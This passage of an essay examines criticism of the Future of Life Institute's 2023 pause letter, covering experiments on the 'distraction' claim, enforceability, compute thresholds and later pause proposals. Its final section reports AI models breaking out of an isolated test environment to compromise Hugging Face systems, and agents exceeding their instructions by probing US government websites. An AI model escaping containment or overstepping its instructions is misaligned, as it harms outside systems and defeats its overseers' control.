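He can hardly have meant both about the same questions. In the tweet, he goes on to discuss security and the danger that companies will lock down their models. In the newsletter, he and Kapoor end the passage on existential risk with nearly the same sentences, and they also write there that they "recognize the need to think about the long-term impact of AI". "These" therefore most likely refers to the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control, and the two insults were probably aimed at the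 question about jobs.

Right after reporting the two insults, Xiang added that such questions were "part of a longtermist mindset that distracts us from current issues". Narayanan did not mention longtermism in the tweets she quoted or in the newsletter. Xiang also said that AI was already reducing the need for certain occupations, which makes the question about jobs look less ridiculous.

### FLI's reply

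FLI said in its FAQs about the letter that it was "absolutely not" indifferent to present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers, concentrated economic power, weapons and environmental damage, and wrote that "these are not mutually exclusive challenges". It also listed measures it supported, including the EU's AI Act and arms control for autonomous weapons. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

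FLI's later work supports its claim to care about both present harms and distant risks. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companion apps. The partnership includes training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting incidents. In September FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty.

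The reply does not refute the distraction claim, because an institute can care about two problems while its most famous letter directs the public towards one of them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that some very important risks "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". In March 2023, neither side had much evidence on whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another.

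### The experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results.

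In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening text about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

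Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p |
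|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-value because they tested many hypotheses, and some will look significant by luck.

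Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically significant. The exception is perceived impact in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points (p = 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold). The third study gives a better reason to doubt this decrease than the p-value does, because it had more people and found a small increase. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they had no consistent evidence of distraction is fair.

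Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The question about likelihood covered only the next ten years, which may have contributed to the difference in likelihood, since many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it later.

These experiments measure what individuals think after reading a few headlines, and a participant can raise both ratings at once. Critics such as Luccioni were worried about newspapers, parliaments and charitable foundations, which have to divide limited space, time or money among issues.

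### Laws, money and public interest

The evidence on institutions is patchier, but most of it also goes against the distraction claim. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, months after existential risk had become front-page news. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November gives the critics more support. Three of its four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international and national processes were better placed to handle present harms.

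Groups working on present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, following a 2021 grant of $1 million over three years. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, following an earlier grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the spring of 2023 than before.

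Interest in AI as a whole was rising sharply at the time, so present harms could have gained money and attention and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction. The effect on news coverage is even harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarming stories about AI often follow existential themes, but this does not show that editors dropped stories about bias to make room for them.

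When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in April 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and said that his fears about both had not come true. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each other's work, for example on Biden's order, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

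Other critics have kept a milder version of the argument. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out the position of a group that works mainly on present and near-future harms. The group accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but thinks superintelligence and AGI get far too much, while "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". FLI could agree on the need for urgent governance, since it asked for audits, liability and a regulator in 2023.

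## Whether a six-month pause could have been carried out

Sasha Luccioni told Vice that the letter proposed a "very vague and ineffective" way of dealing with AI's dangers. Xiang herself complained that Bengio and Tegmark had spoken to reporters "without addressing a single concrete measure beyond the six-month pause". Neither explained what would go wrong if the labs or a government tried to carry out a pause, though critics elsewhere did.

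### The case that nobody could enforce it

By 29 March, Andrew Ng had called the pause "a terrible idea" on Twitter and said there was no realistic way to implement it without government enforcement. He thought such enforcement would be "anti-competitive" and "awful innovation policy". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported Ng's view and pointed out that FLI had not defined a model's power or explained how anyone would verify that the labs had stopped. In April an AI ethicist told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the letter was unactionable and unenforceable.

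Ng's point about enforcement is largely consistent with FLI's position, since FLI proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. But FLI did not name an agency that could impose one or a law that the agency could use. In the same letter, it asked for "new and capable regulatory authorities," so it presumably knew that the existing ones were inadequate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that FLI was treating AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which governments can contain because they are expensive and few people have the expertise. Language models cost far less, the price was falling quickly, and the expertise had already spread. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model took up 4 gigabytes, ran on a 2020 MacBook Air and was roughly as capable as GPT-3. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to use product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a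 search engine and a medical assistant. They also pointed out that a pause on new models would not help people already harmed by existing ones.

This is a strong argument against recalling models already in circulation, but FLI had not proposed that. GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips and months of work to train, so a laptop that can run a compressed model could not train a new one on that scale. Very few companies could in 2023, and FLI only needed those companies to stop.

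FLI cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research after halting some of their experiments. The comparison makes the AI pause look easier to carry out than it would have been, because most of those biologists were publicly funded university researchers with no product to sell, while the AI companies were already selling theirs.

### The measures beyond the pause

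Xiang's complaint about a lack of concrete measures concerned what two men said at a press conference. It is slightly unfair to Bengio, who had at least mentioned audits. It would be wrong if applied to the letter, in which the Future of Life Institute called for seven measures that Xiang did not mention: AI regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large computing clusters, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The letter gave each only a phrase, so Luccioni's description, "vague", was fair.

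Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published a much fuller version, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It recommended that independent auditors certify high-risk systems before release. Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Governments would make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities, and firmware in the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

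The brief from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed concrete measures, but none of its seven recommendations was a procedure for stopping the labs that spring. FLI offered them "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". The controls on computing power came closest, but they required governments to monitor data centres and manufacturers to change their chips, which would have taken far longer than the pause. FLI also reported that Chinese AI groups had already got round American export controls by renting chips from cloud companies. In its FAQs, FLI conceded that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

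### What counts as "more powerful than GPT-4"

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear which systems the pause would cover. FLI answered in the FAQs that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was "a good proxy for how powerful it is". A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some compute threshold, though FLI did not suggest a number.

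A standard rule gives a rough figure for a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes the model about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so the limit has to be based on an outside estimate. FLI's brief reproduced one by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI, who estimated that GPT-4 used about 7,000% more training compute than GPT-3, or 71 times as much. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying by 71 gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.

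Two later models show what a limit at that level would have covered. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | About 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
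| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 170% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 15% |

The limit would have stopped Meta but not DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported, scoring 90.2% to Llama's 73.8% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Much of the saving in computation came from DeepSeek-V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters to process each token.

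The figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations is fairly easy to check. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for all of the training. Dividing the operations by that time gives a little over 300 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within the chip's rated speed. A regulator with access to the data centre's records could do the same calculation and catch a company whose figures were inconsistent.

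The regulator could not keep the compute figure tied to capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer can get about 1.7 times as much out of the same compute after six months, and more than 20 times as much after three years. FLI's brief mentioned in passing that better algorithms would reduce the resources required. The rule also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding success at tasks, and they would have to count those operations separately.

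Mitchell identified a real gap in the letter, but FLI could have filled it with a crude compute limit, which would have been enough for six months if OpenAI had disclosed GPT-4's compute. Governments have since written compute thresholds into their rules. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less compute than either threshold.

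### What the signatories expected

Xiang wrote that signatories had "walked back their positions" and gave two examples. One was Gary Marcus, who had told Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right", which is an ordinary endorsement with a reservation. When the six months ran out, Marcus said he was "just as concerned now as I was then, if not more so", according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

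Emad Mostaque is a better example, because he tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause, which the letter was written to call for, was "the best idea". But FLI's April brief quoted him saying it was time to "take a pause for the good of everyone", and FLI still listed both men as signatories on 5 May. "Hedged", the word FLI used in its FAQs, describes them more accurately than "walked back".

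Doubts like Mostaque's were common among signatories. Struckman and Kupiec's survey found that "almost none of them signed with considerable hope for a six-month pause". Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told them he did not believe anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because the big names on the list would get the public's attention.

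Others wanted to reach governments or to help the companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to keep to it.

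Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, and then to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because a message from an MIT address was sure to reach them. Their small sample therefore leans towards MIT and towards people FLI had approached personally. They also ran the survey some weeks after the letter came out, when the labs had shown no sign of stopping, so some signatories may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been. It still seems safe to say that many early signatories saw the pause as a way of raising the alarm. If so, Luccioni's use of the word "ineffective" would not have surprised them.

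### What became of the pause

The labs did not agree to a pause, and no government imposed one. In mid-April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". For a while, OpenAI may therefore have been doing part of what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted, but nobody outside the company could check. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. At the end of that month, *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

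In September Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a race, and that "no company can pause alone". He considered the letter a success because it had made alarm about AI respectable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the coming British summit. FLI had stated a more ambitious aim on 31 March, when its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and coordinate. Marcus was less satisfied, complaining of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

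Anthony Aguirre gave the best short account of why the pause had failed. He said political leaders needed the legal and technical ability to halt development, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Critics who doubted that the pause could be enforced had said nearly the same thing in March.

FLI dropped the six-month term in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes Stuart Russell as saying that this was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A condition for lifting the prohibition makes more sense than a fixed term, since nobody had explained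 why six months would be enough. But it is no easier to enforce, and "superintelligence" is harder to measure than "more powerful than GPT-4".

### OpenAI's own pauses in 2026

OpenAI has since stopped some of its own training twice. In July 2026, its models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face systems. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

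The next pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The public learned of the halt on 26 September, when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it, just after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

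| | FLI's letter, 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six months | Two weeks, with the largest run held for longer | Eleven days |
| What stops | Training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Some reinforcement learning | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Who stops | All labs | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who checks | Outsiders, since the pause must be "verifiable" | OpenAI | OpenAI |
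| Purpose | Shared safety protocols, with outside audits | OpenAI's own monitoring and security | OpenAI's own safeguards |

These pauses show that a company can stop its largest training runs when it wants to. OpenAI now has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Tegmark's remark that no company can pause alone was too strong, at least for a pause of a week or two after a frightening incident. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and its rivals did not have to join in. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

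The August pause is closer to the proposal in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, than to the letter's. The paper suggests that developers should stop certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which removes the letter's arbitrary date and its comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI stopped partly because of such a finding, but under the paper's scheme every other leading developer would have stopped too.

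Altman has come to favor something similar. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that he told his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention, which is roughly what FLI asked for in 2023. However, Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

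Mitchell's question has also come up again. OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI would judge a model's level partly by perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text. Unlike compute, perplexity measures the trained model, so it does not go out of date when training methods improve. It may still miss skills that a model gains through reinforcement learning. Like FLI, OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold.

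A compulsory pause exists only as a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, which is another dispute about which systems to restrict. By then Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. As of 5 December the Act has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.
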